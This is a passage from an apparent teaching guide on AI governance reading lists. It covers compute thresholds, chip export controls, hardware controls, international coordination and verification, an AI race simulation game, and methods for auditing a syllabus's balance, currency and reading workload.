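Their main argument holds up better. Regulators still need a measure that is available before release, and lowering the threshold would catch more of the models that matter. A June proposal by Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The money test keeps small firms out as computing gets cheaper. It would also exempt a small, well-informed group that trained a dangerous model for a few million dollars, a case that better algorithms make more likely. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

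Hooker's alternatives also have problems. If the law covers the top few percent of each year's models, a developer can't be sure in January whether it will apply to a model released in June. A risk index probably measures danger better, but officials can calculate it only after they have a model to test. A sensible compromise is a low compute threshold for notification, with capability tests for everything else. The EU's system is already fairly close to this, since a provider can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless and the Commission can classify one below it as a systemic risk.

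The evidence is much less damaging to the broader case for governing compute. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the link between one training run and one model's abilities has weakened, so a government might do better to look at how a company uses all its chips.

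*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor checking, and then move compute out of research on making their models more capable. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research, 19% for serving customers, and 4% for systems that detect misuse. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and say that this would most likely not be enough. Students should ask how an auditor would tell capabilities research from safety research, since the same experiment can serve both.

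An older objection concerns detection. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts that thresholds were a reasonable way to get the leading companies to talk to the government, but doubts that they can support anything more burdensome. If developers learn to train one model across many distant sites, inspectors can't rely on finding a single enormous data centre.

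### Export controls as a lesson in ageing

A chip export control has to define the chips it covers, and companies design products to fall outside the definition. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that were very fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. The second condition mattered because a large training run is divided among thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later the government dropped the condition on connection speed, which brought those chips under the rule, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

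Heim's list includes both versions of the rule and little after them. Since then American policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Framework, which extends controls to most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the Framework and not enforce it |
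| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to allow H20 sales, then arranges to take 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse |

The Framework sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, China and other countries under arms embargoes faced a near-total ban, and everyone else faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the department announced that it was withdrawing it. A syllabus written that February that presented the rule as current policy would have been out of date before the end of term.

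The technology explains only some of these changes. Students need to know about connections between chips to understand why the 2022 rule failed. But the government changed its policy on the H20 between April and July 2025 even though the chip was the same. What changed was the government's priorities, which included slowing China's progress, protecting Nvidia's sales and having something to trade in negotiations. A unit that explained the chips but left out the bargaining would not help students predict the next rule.

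Teachers should therefore assign a lasting argument about export controls and look up the current rule in the week of the class. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts US AI compute at about nine times China's and argues that this advantage, more so than a few months' lead in research, would let the US slow down without losing. One objection he considers is that export controls might fail. Students could work out how far the ratio would have to fall to change his conclusion, and whether sales of the H200 bring it closer to that point.

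The 2025 Good Authority podcast with Jeffrey Ding offers a good opposing view. Ding argues that a country's lead depends mainly on spreading a technology through its economy. If so, a ninefold advantage in chips may matter less than it seems. Parrack can reply that more chips also let a country run more AI workers throughout its economy, so the two partly disagree about what limits adoption.

### Controls built into the chip

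After a chip leaves the country, officials have little idea who is using it or for what. Some researchers want to build controls into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe limits on the connections between chips, so that nobody can link enough of them for a very large training run. They also describe chips that an authority could restrict remotely, and a system that requires several parties to approve a risky run before it can start.

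Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, is one of the most detailed proposals on Heim's list. Under this proposal, chips would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would later give an inspector a record of the training run, and the inspector would check whether the fingerprints match it. This could show that a developer obeyed a limit without revealing the model to the public, and could also be a basis for verifying international agreements.

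*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why even a perfect meter on every chip would miss some risks. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computing time for each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. They can distil a large model into a small one with much less compute than it took to train the large one. Fine-tuning, which can remove safeguards, typically takes under 1% of the compute used for pretraining, too little to attract attention.

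Politics is a further obstacle. Buyers may not trust a foreign government with the power to inspect or switch off their chips, even if the mechanism is hard to tamper with. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, which the company denied building. If customers turn to other suppliers for this reason, the controls weaken the concentrated supply chain they depend on.

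### An updated list for two sessions

This list suits two sessions of two hours each for students who already know what parameters and training are. The three readings from 2024 set out the positions to test against the newer evidence.

| Session | Reading | What to assign | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | Introduction | Learn why compute is easier to govern than data, and what could go wrong |
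| 1 | Heim and Koessler, 2024 | Executive summary | Understand thresholds as a first filter |
| 1 | Hooker, 2024 | Section 1 | Opposing view: a fixed threshold is likely to fail |
| 1 | Kaplan, 2026 | Whole article | Test both positions against recent models |
| 2 | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026 | Section 4 | Find ways around a control built into the chip |
| 2 | Parrack, 2026 | The compute advantage and the objections | Judge what export controls are supposed to protect |
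| 2 | Good Authority's podcast with Jeffrey Ding, 2025 | Whole episode | Opposing view: inventing or owning the most isn't enough |
| 2 | Larsen and Dean, 2026 | The two-part proposal | Consider a rule about a company's total compute |

Law students could replace Heim and Koessler's paper with *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from a law journal. Officials with little time could read Cohere's primer instead of Hooker's essay.

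The first session can begin with the Llama calculation. The teacher then describes three invented models. The first took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The second took 9.5 × 10²⁵ for pretraining and 14% more afterwards. The third took 8 × 10²⁴ in total but scores highest on tests of hacking ability. Students decide which models the EU's presumption, SB 53 and Anthropic's proposed threshold would cover, assuming that each developer is large enough. The third model falls below all three thresholds, though the European Commission could still classify it as a systemic risk. Each group then rewrites one of the rules to cover that model and explains what burden the change would place on a university laboratory.

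For the second session, the teacher brings a copy of the current American export rule with the date removed. Students identify which chips it covers, what a company could change to avoid it, and who gains if the government leaves that loophole open. They then compare the rule with the April and July 2025 decisions on the H20 chip and say which facts changed between those two decisions.

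## Choosing readings on international coordination

Readings on what governments might decide together go back further than those on export rules, which a single government sets. The best early list is Remco Zwetsloot's *Syllabus: Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), a 19-page document that grew out of a two-week research bootcamp he organised at Yale in May that year. GovAI still hosts it.

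### Two lists from 2018

Zwetsloot wrote for people new to both AI and international relations, AI people curious about the international side, and international relations people who want to work on AI. He says some groups may be able to skip or skim certain sections, but doesn't say which groups can skip which sections. He marks only the part on AI trends and national strategies as safe to leave for later. He also assumes basic familiarity with AI, which is awkward for readers who are new to it.

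Teachers have to decide which readings to cut for each group of students. International relations graduates can probably skim the theory section, which covers bargaining, verification, signalling, deterrence, the balance between attack and defence, and institutions. AI researchers need that section more than any other. Complete beginners need a much shorter list that starts with an introduction to how AI models work.

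The rest of the syllabus applies the theory to arms control, races, historical analogies and the role of government. The economics readings cover whether rivals try harder when they are close together or far apart. Early models treated a "patent race" as a single contest with a fixed end, while later ones had firms competing over a sequence of inventions. Zwetsloot finds the economists' case studies short on detail. He also notes, as a caveat to the arms race readings, that weapons use up money a government could have spent elsewhere, whereas investment in AI may pay for itself. The readings on government are a few books, such as William McNeill's history of technology and armed force since AD 1000, that are too long for a weekly class.

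*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Reading List*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, is simpler. It sorts items by type, such as podcasts, official documents and CNAS's own publications, and has no annotations. At least seven items appear on both lists, including China's national AI plan of July 2017. CNAS promised continual updates, but the newest dated entry is from April 2018.

The readings on theory and arms control history in Zwetsloot's list still hold up. His main recommendation on arms control, a book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, was already 56 years old when he listed it. From the CNAS list, a teacher could keep the official documents as history and *Machine Learning for Policymakers* by Ben Buchanan and Taylor Miller as a gentle introduction. The national strategies on both lists are out of date, and so are most of CNAS's opinion pieces about who will win.

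Zwetsloot admits that his reading list is heavily Western and includes little on economic competition, domestic politics or long-term international governance. The CNAS list has a similar tilt, but CNAS doesn't warn readers about it. Both lists are much more useful for understanding rivalry than for learning what could be done about it.

### Why states race or cooperate

Two of Zwetsloot's theory readings are enough for a first session. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", Robert Jervis explains how a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. The problem is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws is hard to classify this way, because a government can use it to repair its own networks or break into someone else's.

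James Fearon's "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" is harder, but a small calculation makes it manageable. Suppose two states agree to slow down AI development. Each year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of them, and each year in which both race is worth 1. A state that secretly races while the other holds back gets 5. Once the other side discovers this, both race for good. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be how much a state values next year compared with this one. If discovery takes a year, keeping the agreement pays when

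3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

which works out to *d* ≥ 0.5. If discovery takes two years, *d* has to be at least about 0.71. If a year's secret lead is worth 20 instead of 5, it has to be about 0.89 even with discovery after one year. Students can see from this why faster inspection helps, and why a leader who expects a decisive victory is so hard to hold to a deal.

Fearon argues that states which care a lot about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but also bargain harder over its terms because they will have to live with them for longer. Talks can therefore drag on even when both sides would keep the resulting deal.

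For a reading about AI itself, the class can read "Racing to the Precipice" by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams that know more about each other's progress may take greater risks, because a team that sees it is slightly behind has a reason to cut safety work. Diplomats usually assume the opposite, that openness calms a rivalry. Zwetsloot says that none of the early papers on AI races go very deep, so students should debate the result rather than treat it as a finding about real governments.

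### Which matters need international rules

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the cost of cooperation. Negotiations are slow and expensive, so governments should save them for problems that they can't handle well alone. The paper looks for four reasons to go international, and each is easy to illustrate:

- *Cross-border externalities*: criminals in one country use a model released in another.
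- *Regulatory arbitrage*: a company moves its work to wherever the rules are weakest.
- *Uneven governance capacity*: a small state has nobody who can test a frontier model.
- *Interoperability*: two countries require labels on AI-generated images that each other's software can't read.

Dennis and colleagues apply these to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international work on overseeing companies that provide computing power, content provenance (where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, training data provenance, chip distribution and reducing bias.

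A class should rate the nine areas before seeing these answers. Many students will probably put bias or privacy near the top because they care about them, but the paper is about which areas need international coordination, and a country can pass a strict law against biased hiring software on its own. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, wrote a summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, which is enough for officials who need only the framework.

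Ajunwa and Chang's (2026) blog post, *Governing A.I. Across Borders*, is a good opposing text. They argue that tracing the origins of both training data and generated content demands global cooperation. Dennis and colleagues see a strong case only for generated content. To decide who is right, students can apply the four reasons to a case where a developer in one country copies a photograph from a website in another.

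### One agency or many

The next reading, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is about which institutions should govern AI internationally. It argues that no single body will be enough. It predicts a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and none in overall charge, like those that deal with climate change. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI had proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea.

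The paper assigns this complex four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits, and protecting collective security. Governments can work on all four at once, choose different members for each, and start with voluntary codes where a treaty isn't feasible. But overlapping bodies may leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or set up a rival.

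The most teachable example is the Financial Action Task Force, an informal club that the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It rates countries' rules, and its ratings matter because private banks avoid countries on its blacklist and because the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that a similar body could rate countries' AI rules and steer companies away from countries with lax ones. It also warns that rival blocs could copy the method and that poorer countries may see it as another set of rules imposed by the rich.

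Carnegie agrees with Dennis and colleagues on much, including the value of monitoring incidents, but they disagree about data. Carnegie thinks governments should explore a model based on the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries share in the profits from their genetic resources, so that developing countries could control and be paid for data that foreign companies collect. Dennis and colleagues see a weaker case for international coordination in some areas, including privacy and the provenance of training data.

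Dennis and colleagues rank policy areas by how much countries would gain from acting together, while Carnegie pays more attention to what governments will accept. Oversight of computing providers ranks high for potential gains, but it is part of the security work that Carnegie expects to be hardest. A student writing a memo needs both standards, since a minister can waste years pursuing a valuable agreement that other governments won't sign.

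Several shorter pieces cover institutional design. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of other regimes to weigh the case for centralisation. A central body has more political power and avoids duplication, but it may be slow and brittle, and strict rules may keep countries from joining. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, identify competition between states and the poor condition of existing institutions as barriers to coordination, and favour strengthening those institutions over founding a new one. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also recommends a distributed system, with better access to standards bodies for low- and middle-income countries.

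*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) is the best counterweight because it describes what new institutions would do. Its four models are a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set and monitor standards, a partnership to widen access, and a joint project for safety research. Several contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such institutions would affect, so a class could ask what each company would gain.

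### Nuclear, biological and internet comparisons

Nearly all these proposals rely on comparisons with other technologies. Zwetsloot gives the best advice on using such comparisons, which is to compare particular problems. "AI is like electricity" is too abstract to test, but the claim that compliance with a certain AI agreement would be as hard to verify as compliance with a biotechnology agreement is specific enough to be right or wrong.

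The comparison between AI and biotechnology works well for access, because few barriers keep people from using either. It is weaker for law, since biotechnology developed alongside existing rules on disease and biological weapons. The Cartagena Protocol's clearing-house, where governments share information on genetically modified organisms, may be worth copying, and Carnegie proposes a similar registry for civilian AI research.

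Internet governance shows that private firms can have a place in an international body, since governments, companies and civil society groups all have a role in the non-profit that coordinates domain names. But the US, the EU and China adopted different rules on what people may do online, and elections for the leadership of the UN's telecommunications agency have become fights between blocs. Countries may continue to coordinate on technical matters even when political disputes make common rules on surveillance or speech impossible. Microsoft has published a free collection of further cases, in which outside experts each examine an existing global institution. Microsoft's own conclusions deserve more scepticism than the experts' chapters because the company would be subject to many of the rules under discussion.

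The nuclear analogy is the most popular and deserves an hour of its own. IAEA inspectors check a country's declared nuclear material against what is actually there, so plutonium diverted to a weapons programme would be missing from their count. This method could work for chips, but it fails for AI models because someone can steal a model by copying the file, which leaves the original in place and the count unchanged.

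The political bargain behind nuclear controls is also an imperfect model for AI. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Carnegie points out that the US and the Soviet Union both feared mutual destruction and both restricted supply, so a country that wanted a reactor had to accept their conditions. Today a country that finds American conditions on AI too strict may be able to turn to China.

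*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) tries to rebuild the bargain around hardware. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This removes the copying problem, but the threat works only while China can't supply enough good chips of its own, and it gives China a strong reason to try. A defender can answer that the US still has several times as much computing power as China, so the threat has force for now. The class can then look up the facts about chip production.

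### How anyone could check

When states can't observe whether others comply, Zwetsloot notes, agreements often don't emerge at all. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists what outsiders could verify now or soon:

- how much computing power a developer has, and how it divides this between training models and running them
- roughly or precisely where the hardware is
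- where training data came from
- whether the developer followed safety testing procedures

The brief lists human auditors first among its methods. It is short enough for officials, and it fits well after the unit on computing power, because students will already know why chips are easier to count than algorithms.

Students can then work out what an inspector would have to find. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's practical speed of about 490 trillion operations a second, a run of that size takes about 2.4 million chip-days. A government with 20,000 hidden chips would need about four months, and one with 5,000 would need more than 15. Yearly inspections could therefore catch the smaller site in time but miss the larger one, unless something else, such as its electricity use, revealed it. Nuclear inspectors set their goals similarly, by asking how much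 material a bomb needs and how quickly someone could make one.

Newcomers tend to overlook the security risks of inspections. Zwetsloot lists an early paper by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Their later article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argues that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets an enemy could use. An inspector who confirms what a data centre is doing also learns where it is and how well its owners protect it. A class should decide which facts on the UN's list a government would refuse to disclose to a rival, and whether the treaty would still work without them.

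### Readings on China, India, Africa and middle powers

A reading list on coordination with only American and British authors leaves out perspectives from most of the countries that would have to agree. The Carnegie Endowment observes that policymakers in developing countries tend to see AI as an opportunity, while those in richer countries tend to focus on its dangers. It also stresses that access to AI is different from a say in its rules. For example, a British-led programme to spend $100 million on AI in Africa may provide computers and training without giving any African government a vote on standards.

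Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which Zwetsloot chose, is still good background on China's 2017 AI plan. Students should also read an official text, either the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 or the action plan of July 2025, when China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) explains domestic regulation. China has had binding rules for chatbots since August 2023, which students would not learn from American accounts of the race alone.

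*India's AI Strategy* (2024), by Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu, describes a government that wants to encourage its own companies and speak for other developing countries. When Carnegie published it, it was not yet clear what India's rules would look like. The Indian government published guidelines in November 2025 that rely mainly on existing law, so it makes sense to assign the two together.

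The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the natural primary source for Africa. It pairs well with Jane Munga's article on AI governance in Africa from the Stanford syllabus, because students can compare what governments have promised with the obstacles to delivering it. The easiest places to start on middle powers (countries with some influence but no leading AI company) are Mahrenbach's essay collection and the first unit of AIGS's Canadian course.

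These readings are better spread through the course than all saved for a last session on "other perspectives". An instructor can assign each student a country in the first week. When the class reaches the proposal to rate countries' AI rules, the student assigned Kenya can ask who does the rating, and the student assigned India can decide whether to join the club or start another.

### Playing the race in class

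Some aspects of international coordination are easier to grasp through a game. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game from researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere, players run governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Intelligence Rising*, a guide from CSER, the Cambridge centre where the game began, describes a session of about four hours with four to twelve players. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years.

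Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain the rules of the first tabletop version. Two teams played states and two played multinational technology companies. In each round, a team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to spend its research effort on a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries lead to which others. Teams committed to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and then the facilitator worked out all the results together. The game tracked each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

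The two-action limit is clever because it makes players feel the shortage of attention that real ministers complain about. A government that uses one action on a treaty and the other on a cyberattack has none left for unemployment at home.

The study draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) reported on 30 earlier events that used a less settled version of the game. In the 43 games, players repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Races made the situation less stable, and companies and governments struggled to agree on what they wanted. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

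The game's outcomes are not forecasts. The game begins with conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so we should expect racing to cause harm in it. Facilitators also decide what happens when a team tries something unusual, which builds their own views into the story. The evidence is indirect because it comes from interviews in which an expert in structured interviews asked three senior facilitators what they had noticed, and facilitators may remember the dramatic games best. According to the preprint by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), only seven of the games were part of university courses, so the results are weak evidence of how well the game teaches a typical class.

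Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their game as mainly a teaching game, and it should work well as one. A teacher can ask which agreement broke first, whether anyone could have noticed the cheating sooner, and what the result would have been with inspections in every round. That discussion leads back to the calculation about discovery after one year or two.

CSER asks organisations that want a session to contact it for a quote. A teacher without a budget can adapt *AGI Development Role Playing Game*, a do-it-yourself version for 8 to 20 players and up to three organisers. Its teams are the American and Chinese governments, Tencent, Alphabet and the AI alignment community. I'd replace one company with a team of middle powers that controls something the others need, such as a factory for chip equipment. Otherwise students may think that only two governments matter. In a two-hour class,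 two rounds and 40 minutes of discussion are more useful than rushing to reach 2040 in the game.

### The list in December 2026

Several of Carnegie's predictions can now be checked. It expected a permanent scientific body to come first, probably growing out of the report on AI science that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. The body did come early, but separately from that report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Bletchley report has also continued, so there are now two assessments, much as one would expect in a regime complex.

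The panel must present a summary to the Dialogue every year, which avoids a weakness of its climate counterpart, whose assessments each take six or seven years. The summary cannot recommend particular policies. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses and schedules the first two Dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Teachers should assign the resolution, which is only a few pages long, with the panel's newest report.

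The focus of the AI summits has shifted from safety at Bletchley to "action" in Paris in February 2025 and "impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. The US and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris. The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in a developing country, and Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027. Students can compare the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and mark which dangers the later one omits and which promises about access it adds. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published a review, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, in July 2026.

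Carnegie also thought a treaty on autonomous weapons was unrealistic. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The US had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so Carnegie may still be right. In a class that meets before the deadline, students can represent countries, draft one article, decide whether to make it binding, and see which countries leave the negotiations.

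| Question | Main reading | Set against it |
|---|---|---|
| Why do states race or cooperate? | Fearon, 1998 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016 |
| Which matters need international rules? | Dennis and colleagues | Ajunwa and Chang |
| What could institutions do? | Carnegie Endowment | Ho and colleagues |
| How could anyone check? | The UN's verification brief | Coe and Vaynman, 2020 |
| Who is left out? | The African Union's strategy | China's 2025 action plan |
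| What has changed? | The UN resolution of August 2025 | The Science Diplomat on Geneva |

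## Checking a syllabus for balance, age and workload

Even when a teacher has chosen readings for every unit, the list can give topics a different weight than the teacher planned. Stanford's course, for example, spends one of its 20 lectures on technical foundations, but more than a third of its required readings are mainly about how AI systems work or how to test them. Counting the readings on each topic takes an afternoon, and the teacher can repeat the count whenever the list changes.

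### How to code a reading

Start by saving a dated copy of the list. Count only required readings, count each one once, and leave out career advice and research training. Then give each reading one code, according to what a student mainly has to understand to discuss it:

- *Technical*: how AI systems or chips work, what they can do, how they fail, and how people test them.
- *Legal*: what a statute, regulation or legal doctrine requires, or how a court should apply it.
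- *Political*: who has power, what they want, how institutions and markets behave, and which new rules or company policies people should adopt.
- *Other*: anything else, such as the Ursula Le Guin story in Stanford's last lecture.

Many readings are mixed. Buchanan's paper on the AI triad explains the technology, but its purpose is to advise on national security. For such readings, you can imagine the exam question you would set and code the answer you would expect. You can then write down the second-best code and mark the item as doubtful. This is better than splitting the item half and half, which hides the judgement a colleague might dispute.

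After coding the items, a reviewer can calculate a range for each category. The lowest figure excludes every doubtful item, and the highest includes every doubtful item that could belong there. A conclusion that holds for both figures doesn't depend on how the coder classified the doubtful items.

### The balance of three courses

The table gives this report's own count for Stanford's 2025 course, the governance weeks of ILINA's 2025 seminar, and the first seven weeks of BlueDot's 2023 course. The codes are based on titles, assigned sections and session descriptions, so a teacher who reads every text closely will change some of them. The ranges in brackets show how much the shares of readings change when doubtful items are moved to another category.

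| Course and unit of count | Technical | Legal | Political | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: 128 readings | 38% (24–45) | 17% (13–23) | 39% (29–51) | 6% (6–9) |
| Stanford: 2,588 pages | 29% | 29% | 39% | 4% |
| Stanford: 20 lectures | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| ILINA: 26 readings | 46% (31–50) | 27% (27–31) | 27% (19–42) | 0% |
| ILINA: 167 pages | 56% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| ILINA: 9 classes | 44% | 22% | 33% | 0% |
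| BlueDot: 35 readings | 51% (31–60) | 0% (0–6) | 49% (34–69) | 0% |
| BlueDot: 620 minutes | 54% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| BlueDot: 7 units | 43% | 0% | 57% | 0% |

The page counts are incomplete. Persily and colleagues give page numbers for 111 of Stanford's 128 readings, and Abungu gives page ranges for only six of ILINA's 26. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* gives reading times by week, so the table divides each week's minutes equally among that week's texts.

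Law makes up 17% of Stanford's readings but 29% of its pages, because legal texts average about 35 pages and technical ones about 17. The page count is the best guide to students' time at home, and the session count is the best guide to their time with the teacher. Counting items shows how many texts students are assigned on a subject, but it gives a two-page comment the same weight as a 92-page law review article.

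A count based on few items can also change a lot with how a single item is coded. Nearly half of ILINA's numbered pages come from one report on evaluations by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The technical share of pages is 56% if that report is coded as technical, but 9% if it is coded as political, which is defensible because the report is partly about what evaluations can do for policy.

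The ranges for technical readings overlap too much to tell which of the three courses is the most technical. The result for law is firmer. At most two of BlueDot's 35 readings are legal, and both are mainly about what regulation could look like. Counted by item, at least 27% of ILINA's readings are legal, compared with at most 23% of Stanford's. Abungu was therefore right to warn participants that the topics might look "too legal".

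The version of a syllabus matters too. In the archived course on BlueDot Impact's site, *Unit 1* shares only two of its six core readings with the 2023 cohort's list. Three of the four replacements are technical, so the overall technical share falls only from 51% to 49%. Changes to a different week's readings might have moved that share much more.

A teacher should write down the intended shares, which need not be equal, before counting and then look for gaps. A course with no statutes may be acceptable for people who want to research AI risk, but it needs rebuilding if its stated aim is to prepare regulators.

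### How long the reading takes

For week 8, Stanford's syllabus lists readings totalling 158 pages for the lecture on data and access and 222 pages for the one on copyright and speech. At 30 pages an hour, those 380 pages would take almost 13 hours. BlueDot's current course sets four to five hours of preparation per unit, including exercises.

Thirty pages an hour is also optimistic. Wake Forest University's *Estimation Details* bases its reading rates on the number of words per page, how unfamiliar the ideas are and why the student is reading. For a 600-word page, typical of an academic book, it estimates 25 pages an hour when every idea is familiar, 18 when some are new and 13 when many are. At 18 pages an hour, Stanford's week 8 would take 21 hours. Even a student who skimmed for the main ideas would need about 11 hours.

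These rates are partly guesswork, because Wake Forest University combined laboratory research with its own assumptions. It notes that very little research exists on how long ordinary college work takes. It also reports that students' normal reading speeds range from 100 to 400 words a minute, so one student may need four times as long as another. Rutgers' *Course Workload Estimator* calculates workload from the same table.

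Written work also belongs in the calculation. Stanford's philosophy paper comes to 12 to 14 double-spaced pages. At Wake Forest University's rate of two hours a page for an argument with one revision, it takes 24 to 28 hours, which adds six or seven hours a week to the first four weeks. Wake Forest calls its writing rates far more speculative than its reading rates. Week 8 is a problem even without an estimate, because it has the most numbered pages of any week and the group policy memo is due that Friday.

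ILINA's workload is uneven. Participants watch two videos before the first class, but before the fifth they read two short pieces and 78 pages of a longer report by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Moving the report's background pages to the suggested list would help more than cutting a little from every week.

Official reading times can also understate the workload. In week 7, BlueDot's 2023 list allowed an hour for six texts, including Dafoe's research agenda, an average of ten minutes each. That is enough time to find out what the agenda covers, but not to follow its argument.

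### What students skip

When students don't have time for all the reading, they choose what to skip, and their choices can change the balance of the course. Suppose a Stanford student has five hours for week 8, reads 18 pages an hour and starts with the shortest texts. They will finish 10 of the 16 readings, or 90 pages. The six they skip include the two longest legal articles, Cooper and Grimmelmann's on copyright and Volokh's on libel.

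| Week 8 at Stanford | Technical | Legal | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned pages | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| Pages the student reads | 62% | 12% | 26% |

The student has chosen mostly technical readings from a list that was nearly half law. A law student might do the reverse and skip the papers on memorisation. The teacher would then lead a discussion among students who have read different papers.

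It is better for the teacher to make the cuts. The seven-page congressional report and 15 pages from each of the two long articles would cover the law. Two short technical papers, two short papers on releasing models and a ten-page extract from Seger and colleagues on open-sourcing would bring the total to 83 pages. The list would then be 22% technical, 45% legal and 34% political, almost the same as the original.

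For its current unit on slowing AI development, BlueDot Impact assigns nine pages of Bostrom's paper and names the sections to read in most of the other texts. The reading still takes two hours, but students don't have to guess which parts matter. Courses can also have students read in class. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, assigns no work outside its meetings.

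### Age and events

The median year is the middle one when all the readings are in date order. It is better than the average because one very old text hardly affects it. Among readings that have a date, Stanford's median is 2024 and BlueDot's is 2023. Abungu's list doesn't print the years, but looking them up also gives a median of 2024. So both university-style lists were fairly current when students used them in 2025.

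Printed dates can be wrong, so it helps to check a few before trusting the result. Stanford's list gives 2023 for Joshua Tenenbaum's article "How to Grow a Mind", which came out in 2011. The error doesn't change the median, but a similar one could matter in a list of ten readings.

A reading list with a recent median publication date can also include readings on policies no longer in force. Stanford requires Heim's 21-page explanation of the AI Diffusion Framework, which was published in 2025 and is newer than the typical reading on the list. The government had already abandoned the framework, but the one-page notice of its withdrawal is only supplementary. Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think doesn't need an update, even though it dates from 1950.

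The more useful check is to write one sentence stating what a student would conclude from each reading, then look for events that have changed that conclusion. A primer on standards in BlueDot's 2023 course described the EU as close to passing rules that mostly excluded generative AI. The final AI Act covers general-purpose models, so a student who concluded that the EU doesn't regulate the models underlying chatbots would now be wrong.

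BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, on how AI is governed today, has the same problem. It includes an article about the California governor's 2024 veto of an AI safety bill, but the governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, a year later. A student who reads only the article could reasonably conclude that California has no such law.

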